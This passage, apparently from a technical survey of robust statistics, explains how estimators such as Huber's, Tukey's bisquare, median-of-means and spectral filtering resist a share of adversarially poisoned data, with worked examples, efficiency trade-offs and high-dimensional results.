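At the minimum, the derivatives of these terms add up to zero. The derivative, ψ(t), equals t between −k and k and stays at −k or k outside that range. Each reading therefore pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it, but the pull stops growing beyond k units of spread. A very large k gives the mean, and a k near zero gives the median.

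A computer can find the estimate by repeated averaging. It starts at the median, gives weight 1 to every reading within ks of the current estimate and weight ks/distance to the others, takes the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the example, the common choice k = 1.345 and the MAD-based spread of 0.59 give a ks of 0.80. If the tenth reading is 14, the first round moves the estimate from 10.05 to 10.09, and it settles at 10.1. There, 9.2 and the poisoned reading are both more than ks away on opposite sides, so their effects cancel and the estimate is the average of the other eight. A reading of 1,000 gives the same estimate because its weight is only 0.0008, compared with 0.20 for the reading of 14.

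The estimator needs a robust measure of spread to do this. With the ordinary standard deviation as s, the same procedure gives 10.2 when the false reading is 14 and 56.8 when it is 1,000. The reading of 1,000 inflates s and so widens the cut-off to 421, which gives the false reading hundreds of times more influence on the estimate.

With a robust s, the breakdown point is one half. On normal data with standard deviation 1, the influence of a distant point levels off at 1.64, compared with 1.25 for the median. Multiplying 1.64 by ε = 5% gives a predicted bias of 0.082, and the exact worst case is 0.086 if the spread is known. By a rule of thumb that Loh reproduces from a standard textbook, such linear predictions tend to be accurate when ε is up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to about half of it.

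Huber also derived the best k for a given ε, as the solution of

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k

This gives k = 1.95 at ε = 1% and 1.40 at ε = 5%. "Best" here means the smallest worst-case variance, and the result has two restrictions, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2015). Huber assumed that the spread was known, and he allowed only contamination that is symmetric about the true centre, which causes no bias. An adversary who wants to bias the estimate will put the poison on one side. The median does better against that attack, whatever k the learner picks.

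The constant pull is a drawback because a plainly false reading of one million moves Huber's estimate as much as a reading just beyond the cut-off.

### Redescending M-estimators

A redescending M-estimator reduces the pull of a reading again once it is far enough away, eventually to zero. Tukey's bisquare is a well-known example, with

ψ(t) = t(1 − (t/c)²)² if |t| ≤ c, and 0 if |t| > c

and c usually set to 4.685. The influence of a point rises until it is about 2.1 units of spread from the estimate, then declines, and vanishes at 4.685 units. In the example the cut-off is 4.685 × 0.59 = 2.8, so both 14 and 1,000 get zero weight. The honest readings are symmetric about 10, and the estimate is exactly 10.0.

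An adversary can shift the bisquare estimate more with a moderately false reading than with an extreme one. A false reading of 11.2 moves the estimate to 10.10, farther than a reading of 1,000 can. On normal data with 5% contamination, the most harmful poison lies a little over 2 standard deviations from the true mean and causes a bias of 0.093, slightly more than the worst case for Huber's estimator. So the bisquare protects better than Huber's estimator against gross errors but slightly worse against a careful adversary, at least with these usual settings.

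The bisquare is also harder to compute reliably, because its ρ flattens out at a distance and its equation can have several solutions. Huber's ρ is convex (bowl-shaped), so a search for the minimum cannot stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. When the tenth reading is 1,000, T = 1,000 is one of the bisquare's solutions, because every honest reading is then too far away to affect the estimate. A search that starts from the mean, 109, cannot move, because no reading lies within 2.8 of it. Starting from the median solves the problem here, and with a robust start and a robust estimate of spread, the breakdown point is close to one half. But if the poisoned readings form a tight cluster and the search begins near it, the estimate may settle on the cluster.

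### The median-of-means

The median resists poisoned readings well, but it differs from the mean when the data are skewed. Averages of several readings are less skewed than the readings themselves, so the median-of-means divides the data at random into k blocks of m readings each, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages.

Suppose a random draw sorts the ten readings into the pairs (9.2, 10.3), (9.5, 10.5), (9.7, 10.0), (9.9, 10.8) and (10.1, 14). The averages are 9.75, 10.0, 9.85, 10.35 and 12.05, and their median is 10.0. Replacing 14 by 1,000 raises the last average to 505.05 and leaves the median unchanged. One false reading can spoil only one block, so the adversary needs false readings in three different blocks to control the result. In a large sample split into blocks of m readings, the breakdown point is about 1/(2m), which is 25% for pairs and 5% for blocks of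 ten.

The influence of a single point rises smoothly with its distance and levels off, at about 1.25√m for blocks of size m on normally distributed data, so larger blocks make each poisoned reading more harmful. At ε = 5%, the worst-case bias on normal data is 0.066 for blocks of one (the plain median), 0.096 for pairs and 0.24 for blocks of eight.

On skewed data, larger blocks also have a benefit. For the exponential waiting times with mean 1, the median of the block averages is roughly 1 − 1/(3m), so the error without poison drops from 0.31 for single readings to about 0.03 for blocks of ten. De Juan and Mazuelas show how the two effects combine for light-tailed data:

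1. A share ε of poisoned readings can spoil a share εm of the blocks.
2. The block averages have a standard deviation of 1/√m, so spoiling that share of them moves their median by about εm × 1/√m = ε√m.
3. Skewness adds an error of order 1/m.
4. The two errors are equal when m is of order ε^(−2/3), and the total is then of order ε^(2/3).

At ε = 1%, this means blocks of about 22 readings and an error of order 0.046, ignoring constants. The limit for sub-Gaussian data is of order 0.021, which Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean attains. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no block size beats ε^(2/3) across all sub-exponential distributions, whose tails may be somewhat heavier than sub-Gaussian ones. For the sub-Gaussian class, their evidence that ε^(2/3) is the best possible order is a simulation on half-normal data (normal values with the minus signs removed).

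De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the median-of-means is optimal up to constants for data with finite variance, for data with infinite variance but a finite moment of order 1 + r, and for a class of symmetric distributions. In the first two classes, this holds with up to 40% contamination. Catoni's M-estimator, whose ψ keeps growing but no faster than a logarithm, is also optimal up to constants in those two classes. However, it tolerates less contamination as the tails get heavier, with a limit of 36% for finite variance, 26% for r = 0.5 and 16% for r = 0.1.

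The learner has to choose the number of blocks to suit the data to get these rates. The setting that works for every finite-variance distribution uses slightly more than 2εn blocks, provided the sample is large. With that setting, the bias is still of order √ε even if the data are normal, whereas a plain median would achieve order ε. The trimmed mean adapts better to light tails because its setting depends only on ε, n and δ. This advantage does not seem to extend to symmetric data. In simulations on a heavy-tailed symmetric distribution, de Juan and Mazuelas replaced the largest values with copies of the smallest, and the trimmed mean's error fell more slowly than the median-of-means' error as ε decreased.

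### The estimators compared

The influence and bias columns below are for normal data with a known standard deviation of 1. The bias column gives the worst case under Huber contamination at ε = 5%, where no estimator can have a worst-case bias below 0.066. The trimmed mean discards 10% of the data at each end, and the median-of-means uses groups of two points.

| Estimator | Estimate with 14 | Estimate with 1,000 | Largest influence of a point | Breakdown point | Worst bias at ε = 5% | Typical failure |
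|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.4 | 109 | unlimited | 1/n | unlimited | One false reading |
| Median | 10.05 | 10.05 | 1.25 | 50% | 0.066 | Skewed honest data |
| Trimmed mean | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.60 | 10% | 0.089 | More poison than the share trimmed |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.64 | 50% | 0.086 | Spread measured by the standard deviation |
| Bisquare, c = 4.685 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.77, falling to 0 | near 50% | 0.093 | Search that starts near the poison |
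| Median-of-means | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.77 | 25% | 0.096 | Poison in half the blocks |

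## What robustness costs in statistical efficiency

If nobody has tampered with the data, a robust estimator is usually less precise than the mean. On normal data, the median has an efficiency of 64%, so its variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times the mean's. A learner who uses the median needs 1,571 clean readings to match the precision of the mean of 1,000 clean readings.

Most robust estimators lose far less efficiency. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 and the bisquare with a cut-off of 4.685 both have an efficiency of 95%. Statisticians chose the two constants to produce that figure. The 10% trimmed mean has an efficiency of 94%. With any of these estimators, 5 or 6% more data makes up the loss.

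The Hodges–Lehmann estimator has an efficiency of 95.5% and needs no tuning constant. It averages every pair of readings and takes the median of those averages. A pair is clean only if both its members are, so the estimate stays bounded as long as (1 − ε)² is above one half, which gives a breakdown point of 29%. The median-of-means with blocks of two also takes a median of pair averages, but it uses each reading in only one pair, and its efficiency is 64%. Both estimators have the same worst-case bias of 0.096 standard deviations at ε = 5%. Using all the pairs therefore recovers nearly all the lost efficiency without increasing this bias, though a million readings form about 500 billion pairs.

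### How little contamination reverses the ranking

Efficiency on clean data is a fair measure of cost only if the data really are clean. Tukey's 1960 study of two mixed normal distributions, mentioned in the first section, showed how fragile the ranking is. The wider distribution had the same mean as the other and three times its standard deviation. Tukey compared two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. (The MAD of the previous section uses medians and is a different measure.)

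On clean data the mean absolute deviation has an efficiency of 88%, so the standard deviation is the better choice. With two wide values in every thousand, the mean absolute deviation is already slightly better. When 5% of values are wide, its variance, relative to the size of what it estimates, is half that of the standard deviation. The standard deviation squares each distance, so it varies widely from sample to sample depending on how many wide values each sample contains.

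A learner could hardly spot the problem by looking at the data, because a sample of 1,000 holds only two of the wide values, and about two thirds of such values lie within three ordinary standard deviations of the centre.

Estimates of the centre are less sensitive to contamination. In the same mixture, Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 becomes more efficient than the mean once about 0.9% of the values come from the wider distribution, and the median does so at about 10%. The contamination is symmetric, so it increases the mean's variance without biasing it.

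### The least precision a learner must give up

Huber treated the choice of estimator as a game. The statistician picks the function ψ that sets each reading's pull, the opponent picks a symmetric contamination of size ε, and the payoff is the variance of the estimate in large samples. The opponent's best move is to make the data as uninformative about the centre as possible. The resulting density is

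f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k, and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k

The opponent's best choice, the density f₀, is normal in the middle and has exponential tails, with all the contamination more than k from the center. Huber's estimator with the same k is the most precise estimator for data from f₀. The opponent cannot make this estimator less precise by switching to another symmetric contamination, because ψ already gives any observation beyond k the maximum influence. Neither side can improve by changing its choice alone, so f₀ and Huber's estimator solve the game.

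At ε = 5%, the best k is 1.40. The estimate then has variance 1.05/n on clean data and at most 1.26/n under any symmetric contamination of that size. Under the same contamination, the median's variance can reach 1.74/n, and the mean's can be arbitrarily large.

Hampel posed the problem differently. He asked for the smallest variance on clean data among estimators whose influence function never exceeds a chosen bound c. For a normal mean, with the true mean at zero and a standard deviation of 1, the answer takes a few lines:

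1. In large samples the variance of an estimate is E[IF(X)²]/n, where IF is its influence function.
2. If the true mean moves, the estimate must move with it. This requires E[IF(X)·X] = 1.
3. For any number a, it follows that E[(IF(X) − aX)²] = E[IF(X)²] − 2a + a².
4. The smallest variance therefore belongs to the influence function that lies closest to the straight line aX. Under the bound, that function is the line itself, cut off at c and −c.

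This is again Huber's estimator. The second step also gives a lower limit for c. Since E|X| is about 0.80, an influence bounded by c can satisfy the condition only if 0.80c ≥ 1, so c must be at least about 1.25, a limit the median attains.

The table shows how the tuning constant k trades efficiency against bias on normal data with a known standard deviation of 1.

| k | Efficiency | Extra data for equal precision | Largest influence | Worst bias at ε = 5% |
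|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 64% | 57% | 1.25 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 26% | 1.31 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 90% | 11% | 1.46 | 0.077 |
| 1.345 | 95% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 2.10 | 0.110 |
| No limit (mean) | 100% | 0% | unlimited | unlimited |

The first steps away from the mean lose little efficiency. Lowering k from 2 to 1.345 takes about 4% more data and cuts the worst-case bias by 22%, while going from k = 1 to the median takes over 40% more data and cuts the bias by only 14%.

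The choice between Huber's estimator and the median depends on the sample size. Suppose an adversary places 5% poison far out on one side. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 then has the smaller mean squared error up to about 160 observations, and the median has the smaller error beyond that. With 1% poison, the median becomes the better choice at about 4,500 observations. For a learner with millions of data points, efficiency on clean data matters little unless the poisoned fraction ε is tiny.

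### High breakdown and high efficiency together

In regression, where the learner fits a line or a plane, the robust spread that Huber's estimator needs is harder to get because the distances depend on the fit. S-estimators find the fit and the spread together by choosing the fit whose residuals (the gaps between data and fit) have the smallest robust spread. For a candidate fit with residuals r₁, …, rₙ, the spread is the value s at which

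(1/n) Σ ρ(rᵢ/s) = b

Here ρ rises from 0 to a maximum of 1, so each residual adds at most 1/n to the average. The constant b lies between 0 and 1, and the breakdown point is the smaller of b and 1 − b.

The constant b, which sets the breakdown point, also determines the efficiency. With a bisquare ρ, b = 0.25 gives a breakdown point of 25% and an efficiency of 76%. Raising b to 0.5 increases the breakdown point to 50% but lowers the efficiency to 29%, so the learner needs 3.5 times as much data as it would with a method designed for clean data.

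Victor Yohai's MM-estimators separate the two properties:

1. Compute an S-estimate with b = 0.5 and record its spread s.
2. Keep s fixed from then on.
3. Compute an M-estimate that uses s and a second, wider ρ.

The first ρ determines the breakdown point and the second determines the efficiency. A bisquare with a cut-off of 4.685 in the last step gives 95% efficiency and a 50% breakdown point. This combination made MM-estimators popular, and the statistics package S-PLUS adopted them as its default for robust regression.

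The MM-estimator's higher efficiency comes with more bias when there is some contamination but not enough to cause breakdown. Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*, proved that, under a condition that usually holds, an MM-estimator has a larger worst-case bias than the S-estimator it starts from. For normal inputs and normal noise, both with standard deviation 1, and bisquare functions throughout, their formulas give a worst-case slope error at ε = 5% of 0.56 for the S-estimator with b = 0.5 and at least 0.78 for the MM-estimator with 95% efficiency. At 10% the errors are about 0.9 and 1.2. These errors are far larger than the biases in the table above, partly because the adversary in a regression can choose the inputs as well as the outputs.

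An MM-estimator can have the highest possible breakdown point and near-perfect efficiency and still give a badly wrong slope when one point in twenty is poisoned. The cut-off of 4.685 is high enough that poisoned points at a moderate distance keep most of their effect on the estimate.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Berrendero and colleagues also studied constrained M-estimators, which minimise

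c × (average of ρ(rᵢ/s)) + log s

over both the fit and s, subject to the average of ρ(rᵢ/s) being at most b. The constant c adjusts the efficiency without affecting the breakdown point. For normal data, Berrendero and colleagues showed how to build such an estimator from a given S-estimator so that its worst-case bias is never larger at any ε and is smaller at some, while its efficiency is considerably higher. The S-estimator was simply a poor bargain. A trade-off between robustness and efficiency binds only estimators that are already the best of their kind.

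### Can an estimator be fully efficient and still resist outliers?

Hampel showed that any bound on an estimator's influence raises its variance, so estimators that rely on such a bound for robustness lose some precision. Robustness does not always require this loss. When the model is normal, minimum Hellinger distance estimators have the same unbounded influence function as the mean and the same variance in large samples, yet distant outliers hardly affect them.

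The learner first smooths the data into an estimated density g. It then picks the parameter θ whose model density f_θ is closest to g in Hellinger distance:

H²(f_θ, g) = ∫ (√f_θ(x) − √g(x))² dx = 2 − 2∫ √(f_θ(x)g(x)) dx

Minimising this distance means maximising the overlap ∫√(f_θ g). Suppose a share ε of the data forms a distant cluster with the same shape as the honest data. A model centred on the honest data has an overlap of about √(1 − ε), because its density is almost zero where the cluster lies. A model centred on the cluster has an overlap of about √ε. The first overlap is larger as long as ε is below one half, so the method chooses the model centred on the honest data. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fully efficient in large samples, with a breakdown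 point of 1/2 in specific settings.

The influence function doesn't capture this because it describes the effect of a vanishingly small amount of poison. If 5% of the data form a normal-shaped cluster 10 standard deviations away, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, but the actual shift is below 0.0001. Bruce Lindsay and Ayanendranath Basu showed in 1994 that a class of estimators shares one influence function even though its members differ greatly in robustness.

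When the same 5% cluster is only 2 standard deviations away, the Hellinger estimate moves by a little over 0.08, nearly as much as the mean, which moves by 0.10. The method avoids the trade-off between efficiency and breakdown but gives little protection against poison that looks plausible. It also needs a model for the full shape of the honest data. For continuous data, the learner must choose how much to smooth, and estimating a density becomes very hard in many dimensions.

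The density power divergence is a related method that avoids the smoothing. It weights each reading by f_θ(x)^α, so readings that are unlikely under the model count for less. For a normal mean this gives a redescending M-estimator whose efficiency falls as α increases, from 94% at α = 0.25 to 84% at α = 0.5 and 65% at α = 1. Roy and colleagues prove that the breakdown point for a centre is 1/2 for any positive α, provided the poison follows a shifted copy of the honest distribution.

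They then looked for the best possible exchange between variance and breakdown point within a large family that includes both methods. In the version that needs no smoothing, the learner minimises

G(∫ f_θ(x)^(1+α) dx)/(1 + α) − G((1/n) Σ f_θ(xᵢ)^α)/α

where G is an increasing function. Taking G(x) = x gives the density power divergence. The theorem fixes α and a required breakdown point ε*, and concludes that the best G is a power x^φ with

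φ = −log(1 + 1/α) / log(1 − ε*)

The exponent does not depend on the model or the kind of poison. With α = 1, it is 1 for a breakdown point of 50%, 2.4 for 25%, 6.6 for 10% and 13.5 for 5%. A lower breakdown point means less robustness, but it gives a larger exponent and, according to the theorem, a smaller variance.

The result has two limitations. The learner still has to choose α, which also affects the variance, and Roy and colleagues leave the best choice to future work. The frontier also doesn't help when estimating the mean of normal data, because the choice of G makes no difference there.

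The variances are also wrong in some cases. One example estimates the scale of a gamma distribution, where a fully efficient estimator has a variance of 0.5/n. For α = 1 and ε* = 5% the paper gives an optimal variance of 0.047, less than a tenth of that, which is impossible. The paper's variance formula omits the random variation in the average inside G, although its influence function includes it. Recalculating from the influence function gives variances of 0.80 at a breakdown point of 50%, 0.71 at 25%, 0.67 at 10% and 0.69 at 5%. Lowering the breakdown point improves precision at first, but below about 10% the prescribed exponent makes both the breakdown point and the precision worse, so the claim of optimality is wrong in this example.

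### Accurate estimators cannot be perfectly stable

The measures used so far compare an estimate with the truth. Iverson and colleagues instead study how far an estimate moves when someone alters a share ε of the sample, a quantity they call empirical sensitivity. An estimate's sensitivity can differ a lot from its error. For the median of n normal values, the usual error bound allows one altered point to shift the estimate by an amount of order 1/√n, but the actual shift is of order 1/n.

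An estimator that always answers 7 has no sensitivity and no use, so the question makes sense only for accurate estimators. Iverson and colleagues consider the mean of normal data in d dimensions, where the best error on clean data is of order √(d/n). They prove that any estimator with this accuracy has an empirical sensitivity of at least order

ε + √(εd/n)

The first term arises because an accurate estimator must respond to real changes. In samples too small to reveal the difference, moving a random 1% of the points by one standard deviation produces almost the same data as moving every point by 0.01 standard deviations. The estimator must respond to the second change, so it also responds to the first. For larger samples, the proof pairs draws from two normal distributions whose means are ε apart so that less than a share ε of the pairs differ. Altering the points in those pairs turns one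 sample into the other.

The second term arises even without malicious data. An accurate estimate varies between clean samples, with a variance of order d/n. Suppose we split the sample into 1/ε equal blocks and replace one block with fresh clean data. The squared changes in the estimate from replacing each block in turn must together account for the whole variance, so a typical replacement moves the estimate by a squared distance of at least order εd/n.

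The first term always dominates when estimating a single quantity, but the second can be larger in many dimensions. With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1%, for example, the terms are 0.001 and 0.003, ignoring constants. A known estimator attains the bound up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. The best known efficient method has a second term of order √(ε√(d/n)), or 0.01 in this example. It is an open question whether an efficient method can do better.

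### The cost of not knowing how much data is poisoned

A learner rarely knows ε. For the estimate itself this hardly matters. The median achieves the best order of error without using ε. More elaborate estimators can usually adapt as well, by a general technique called Lepski's method. (Some methods do require ε as an input, including the trimmed mean of the previous section and several for learning from logged decisions, which a later section covers.)

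Stating a margin of error is much harder. For normal data with standard deviation 1 and a small known ε, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a 95% interval of

median ± 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

With a million observations and ε = 1%, this is the median ± 0.029. Without ε, which the data do not reveal, the learner cannot compute the formula. Luo and Gao prove that if the learner knows only that ε is at most 5%, the shortest interval that remains valid in every case has a length of order

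1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

This holds even if the data are perfectly clean and the second term vanishes. For a million clean observations, 1/√(log n) is 0.27, while the usual 1/√n is 0.001. Halving the first figure would take 10²⁴ observations, compared with four million for the second.

The reason is another case of two truths behind one dataset. Suppose a million readings look exactly normal with mean 0. They may be clean. But the true mean may also be r, slightly above zero, with 5% poison from the density

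[φ(x) − 0.95φ(x − r)] / 0.05

which fills in exactly what the honest data lack. This works wherever the expression is positive, which is up to about x = 0.051/r. Beyond that point the honest data alone would be denser than the observed curve, and an adversary who can only add points cannot hide the excess. However, a million normal readings almost never include a value much above 5. If r is about 0.01, the telltale region starts there, and the learner sees nothing wrong. The same holds for a true mean of −0.01, so a valid interval must cover both. Larger samples do reach farther into the tail, but only at the rate √(log n).

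The calculation also shows that the comparison of 0.27 with 0.001 depends heavily on the constants it leaves out. At a million clean observations, a valid interval has to be at least about 0.02 long, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary interval around the mean. A simple way to get a valid interval is to assume the worst case of 5% throughout. The median's bias is then at most 0.066, and with an allowance for sampling error the interval is the median ± 0.07, or 0.14 long. The shortest valid interval at this sample size is therefore between 5 and 35 times as long as the ordinary one. Luo and Gao's interval, which proves that the rate is attainable, would be about 0.9 long, and no realistic sample is large enough to make it shorter than the simple one.

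Outside evidence about ε helps more than additional data. If the learner can establish that at most 1% of the data is poisoned, the simple interval shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.03. Collecting a trillion observations instead of a million would only lower the minimum length from about 0.02 to 0.014.

The loss of efficiency also depends on the kind of data. Luo and Gao find that adaptive intervals shrink faster when the honest distribution has lighter tails, because misplaced honest data are then easier to notice. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) works out the loss for yes-or-no data. It also studies random networks in which an adversary controls some of the nodes. The connection rate in these networks can be estimated as accurately as a binomial proportion, but a confidence interval for it cannot adapt to an unknown ε at all.

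For a mean in d dimensions, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, show that the smallest valid region has a diameter of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

The construction computes a one-dimensional bound in every direction and keeps the points that satisfy every bound, which takes time exponential in d. By contrast, fast algorithms can compute a point estimate with the best error rate without knowing ε.

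Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that the slowness is unavoidable. They consider algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, a class that covers many standard methods. To achieve a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that computing them takes on the order of d^(cm) samples, where c is a constant. Halving the diameter quadruples m, which raises the required number of samples to the fourth power. They match this bound with an algorithm that starts from a robust estimate and searches for weights on the observations that make their first m moments agree with those of a normal distribution.

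## Robust estimation in many dimensions

Estimators for a single quantity do not carry over well to a vector of many numbers, such as the average of a set of images. Suppose clean observations are points in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. The goal is to estimate their centre μ, and an estimate's error is its straight-line distance from μ. With n clean points, the sample mean has an error of about √(d/n).

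Most honest points lie near the mean in one dimension, but almost none do in many dimensions. A point's squared distance from μ is the sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √d. For d = 1,000, this is about 31.6, and 99.7% of honest points lie between 29.5 and 33.7 units from μ.

Suppose an adversary controls 5% of the data and puts all of the poison at a single point, one unit above μ in every coordinate. The poison is then 31.6 units from μ, about as far as a typical honest point, so a distance check cannot remove it without also removing most of the honest data. The poison also looks normal in each individual coordinate. But because it all lies in the same direction from μ, it shifts the mean by 0.05 × 31.6 = 1.58.

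Taking the median of each coordinate gives a larger error than taking the mean, because the poison is only one unit from the centre in each coordinate, close enough to move the median more. The poison shifts each coordinate's median by 0.066, the worst case in one dimension, and over a thousand coordinates these shifts combine to an error of 0.066 × √1,000 = 2.09. Trimming 10% at each end of every coordinate gives an error of 1.98, because a value one unit above average is never among the top 10%, so trimming doesn't remove the poison.

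The geometric median minimises the sum of straight-line distances to the data. Each point pulls on it with the same force, whatever its distance. The pulls from the honest points cancel at μ, and at a distance t from μ they add up to a restoring force of about 0.95 × t/31.6. This balances the poisoned points' force of 0.05 at t = 1.67. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can both have errors of order ε√d even with unlimited data.

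Another common approach is to fit many small random subsamples in the hope that one of them contains no poisoned points. This fails in high dimensions because a subsample must grow with the dimension to be useful. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen points are all clean is about 5 in 10²³.

### The Tukey median

Tukey's extension of the median avoids the factor √d. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For normal data under Huber contamination, a short argument limits its error in a large sample:

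1. Any plane through μ has half of the honest points on each side, so the depth of μ is at least (1 − ε)/2. The Tukey median is at least as deep.
2. Suppose the Tukey median lies at distance r from μ. Take the plane through it at right angles to the line from μ.
3. The far side of this plane holds a share 1 − Φ(r) of the honest points and, at worst, all of the poison. Its total share is at most (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(r)) + ε, which must be at least (1 − ε)/2.
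4. Rearranging gives Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 5%, r is at most 0.132, twice the unavoidable error of 0.066. The bound does not depend on the dimension, but it becomes infinite when ε reaches one third.

The deepest point, however, is NP-hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a direct alternative that takes the median of the data along a very large set of directions and solves a linear program for a point that agrees with all of those medians. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and when d is 1,000, 2^d is about 10³⁰¹. Other estimators with the best possible error have the same problem. According to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026), a multivariate version of the trimmed mean achieves the optimal rate under weak assumptions, but nobody knows how to compute it in polynomial time.

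### How the variance reveals the poison

A learner does not have to find every poisoned point. Suppose the adversary placed 20,000 poisoned points among 380,000 honest ones, each 31.6 units from μ in a random direction. It might be impossible to tell them apart from honest data, but their effects would largely cancel, and the mean would move by only about 0.01. Poisoned points do serious damage only when they shift the mean in a common direction, and this raises the variance along that direction.

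If a share ε of the data is poisoned and this moves the mean by Δ, the poisoned points must lie on average Δ/ε beyond μ in the direction of the shift. They therefore contribute at least ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the average squared distance from μ along that direction. In the example, this is 1.58²/0.05 = 50. The variance is measured from the shifted sample mean, so it is slightly lower, at 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 48.45, compared with 1 on clean data.

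The learner can find this direction quickly from the covariance matrix, a d × d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. In the example, every coordinate has a variance of 0.9975 and every pair has a covariance of 0.0475. No single entry looks unusual, but the variance in the direction that weights all coordinates equally is the sum of the thousand entries in a row, which is 48.45.

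For a low top eigenvalue to prove that the mean is accurate, the honest data must be regular enough that deleting a few points cannot change them much. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set S of honest points (ε, δ)-stable if the following two conditions hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of S:

|average of v·(x − μ) over S′| ≤ δ

|average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

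Deleting up to εn points must not shift the mean by more than δ in any direction, or change the average squared distance from μ along that direction by more than δ²/ε. For a large normal sample and ε = 5%, δ is about 0.11. Deleting the top 5% of points along a line lowers the mean by 0.109, and deleting the 5% farthest from μ along that line lowers the average squared distance by 0.24, which is about 0.11²/0.05.

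Their central lemma states that if an adversary corrupts a share ε of a stable set and the top eigenvalue of the result is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean is within order

δ + √(ελ)

of μ. This works as a certificate, because the learner can compute the eigenvalue without knowing which points are poisoned. The proof compares the surviving honest points with the poison. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups.

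1. Along the line that joins the two means, the variance of the whole sample is (1 − ε) times the honest variance, plus ε times the poison's variance, plus ε(1 − ε)D².
2. This total is at most 1 + λ. Stability keeps the honest variance from falling much below 1 − δ²/ε, and the poison's variance cannot be negative. D is therefore at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε).
3. The sample mean lies εD from the mean of the surviving honest points, which is within δ of μ. Adding the two distances gives the result.

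For normal data with ε = 5%, a top eigenvalue of 1.45 guarantees an error of at most about 0.31 in a large sample, even if the adversary also deletes honest points.

### The filter

If the top eigenvalue is too high, the same calculation shows where to look for the poison. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give a template for an algorithm called a filter. With a refinement they recommend for practice, which is to measure distances from the median, it runs as follows:

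1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the top eigenvalue and the top eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a set threshold, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto v. This gives one number per point. Measure how far each number is from the median of these numbers.
5. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times as many points as honest data would put there.
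6. Remove the points beyond the cut-off and return to step 1.

In the example with 400,000 points, 20,000 of them poisoned, the top eigenvalue is about 48, so the filter projects the points onto the diagonal direction. The projected clean points look like a standard normal sample centered at the projection of μ, and the poisoned points sit 31.6 units above that center. A clean sample of this size would have at most one or so points more than 5 units from the median, but this one has 20,000, which the filter removes. In the second round, the top eigenvalue is about 1.1, as expected for 380,000 clean points in 1,000 dimensions, so the filter stops. It returns a mean with an error of about 0.05, compared with 1.58 before filtering.

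A more careful adversary could scatter the 20,000 poisoned points in the same way as the honest data, around a centre only 4 units from μ, instead of putting them all at one point, where the copies are easy to detect. The poisoned points are then about 31.9 units from μ and as far from one another as honest points are. They move the mean by 0.2, and the variance along the line from μ to their centre is 1.76. When the data are projected onto this line, about 4.4% of the points lie more than 3 units from the median, compared with 0.27% for honest data alone. Removing those points takes out about 16,500 poisoned points and 1,050 honest ones. The remaining 3,500 or so poisoned points are close enough to μ along this line that the mean is only about 0.025 off, apart from sampling error.

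The filter can lose some honest points and still work because it removes more poisoned points than honest ones in each round. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this for normal data. Stability limits how much the honest points can contribute to the variance in any direction, so the poisoned points must account for most of the excess. Because they are only a small share of the data, they can do this only if they lie far from the centre, where honest points are rare. Some cut-off must therefore have many more points beyond it than honest data would produce, and with a suitable choice of cut-off, fewer than a third of the removed points are honest. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2019) compares this step to procedures that test many hypotheses at once and control the share of false discoveries.

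With only a bound on the variance of the honest points, the learner cannot calculate how many of them to expect beyond a given cut-off, so Diakonikolas and Kane make the removal random. Their filter scores the most distant points along v by their squared distance from the mean, gives all others a score of zero, and removes each point with a probability proportional to its score. The poisoned points account for at least half of the total score, so on average the filter removes at least as many poisoned points as honest ones.

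The threshold in step 3 determines how much poison the filter leaves in the data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) reports that an existing implementation uses 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.45 at ε = 5%. At this threshold, the filter does not remove scattered poison if its centre is less than about 3.1 units from μ. Such poison can move the mean by up to 0.15, which is more than twice the unavoidable error under Huber contamination but about a tenth of the mean's error in the original example.

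### Weights instead of deletions, and faster versions

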